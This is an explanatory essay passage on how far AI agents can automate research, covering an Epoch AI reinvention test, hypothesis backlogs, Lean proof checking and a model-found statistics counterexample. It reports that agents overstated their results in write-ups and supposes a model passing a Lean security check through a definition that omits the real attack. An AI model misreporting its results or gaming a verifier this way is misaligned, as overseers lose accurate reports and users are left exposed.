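A model doing research may be able to test its ideas and still fail to think of a good one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a language-model training method that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could run experiments to test their ideas, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

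GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method raised a score from 50 to 60, these results would be scores of 51.5 and 50.2. Epoch AI also tried two newer models with prior knowledge of the method, which did better but did not fully match it.

An experiment could show the agents whether an idea worked, so the main difficulty was finding a good one. The experiments met Wei's condition that people agree on what counts as success, but they were slow and expensive, so an agent could not test thousands of ideas in a few seconds. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups, so being able to run an experiment did not ensure that they judged its outcome correctly.

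The company Prime Intellect got a similar result in 2026 when it had agents try to improve a measurable target without internet access. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked resembled published ones. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The Epoch AI result, which covers only one invention and a few models, could therefore soon be out of date.

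In other research, testing may become the bottleneck if AI speeds up the early stages, such as generating ideas, more than the later ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders and policymakers, and warns that peer reviewers will need help to keep up.

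A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even if AI also speeds up testing. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test 10. If AI raises these numbers to 20 and 12, the laboratory tests more than before, but its backlog grows by 8 a month. A scientist with a hundred untested ideas may be unable to run enough experiments, or may be unable to tell which three ideas are worth testing.

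Good ideas and the means to test them could therefore both be scarce. Models might produce plausible ideas faster than laboratories can test them, but rarely produce one that works as well as the best human ideas. If so, a quick way to predict which ideas would succeed in experiments would help with both problems.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid much of this bottleneck by having the proof assistant Lean check their proofs. In the formula for repeated sampling, this makes f, the chance that a wrong answer passes, practically zero. A model can then try 10,000 proofs of a theorem, more than the number of diets any laboratory could test, and if only one is correct, Lean will accept it and reject the rest.

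This helps explain why AI has recently done so well in mathematics, including the Lean-checked results about the permanent and 3-SAT. Finding those proofs was still difficult. Lean can confirm that a finished part of a proof is correct, but it can't show whether the missing parts exist. A model may prove nine of its ten planned steps, and the tenth may then turn out to be false.

Some mathematical results are easy to test without a formal proof. Many scientists who test thousands of hypotheses at once use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to keep the average share of false alarms among their reported findings below a chosen limit. Experts had long assumed that it also works for a common type of correlated data, but nobody had proved it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*, the statistician Edgar Dobriban used GPT-5.6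 Sol Pro to construct a case where the limit is 10% but the actual rate is 10.4%. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had failed to find such a case in about 20 hours with several agents.

Simulations confirmed that the case the model found broke the limit. The difference is small, but with 90,000 simulated data sets it would be at least four times the standard error, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Experts had not found such a case in decades, but anyone with the code can now check this one.

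Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe Lean as a perfect verifier of limited use, because it can't process every mathematical proof. Most questions outside mathematics have no proof to check. Lean also checks only that a proof establishes the statement someone has written, not that the statement means what they intended. A model asked to prove that a program is secure could pass the check by using a definition of security that leaves out the attack the program's users worry about. Somebody still has to read the definition, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.
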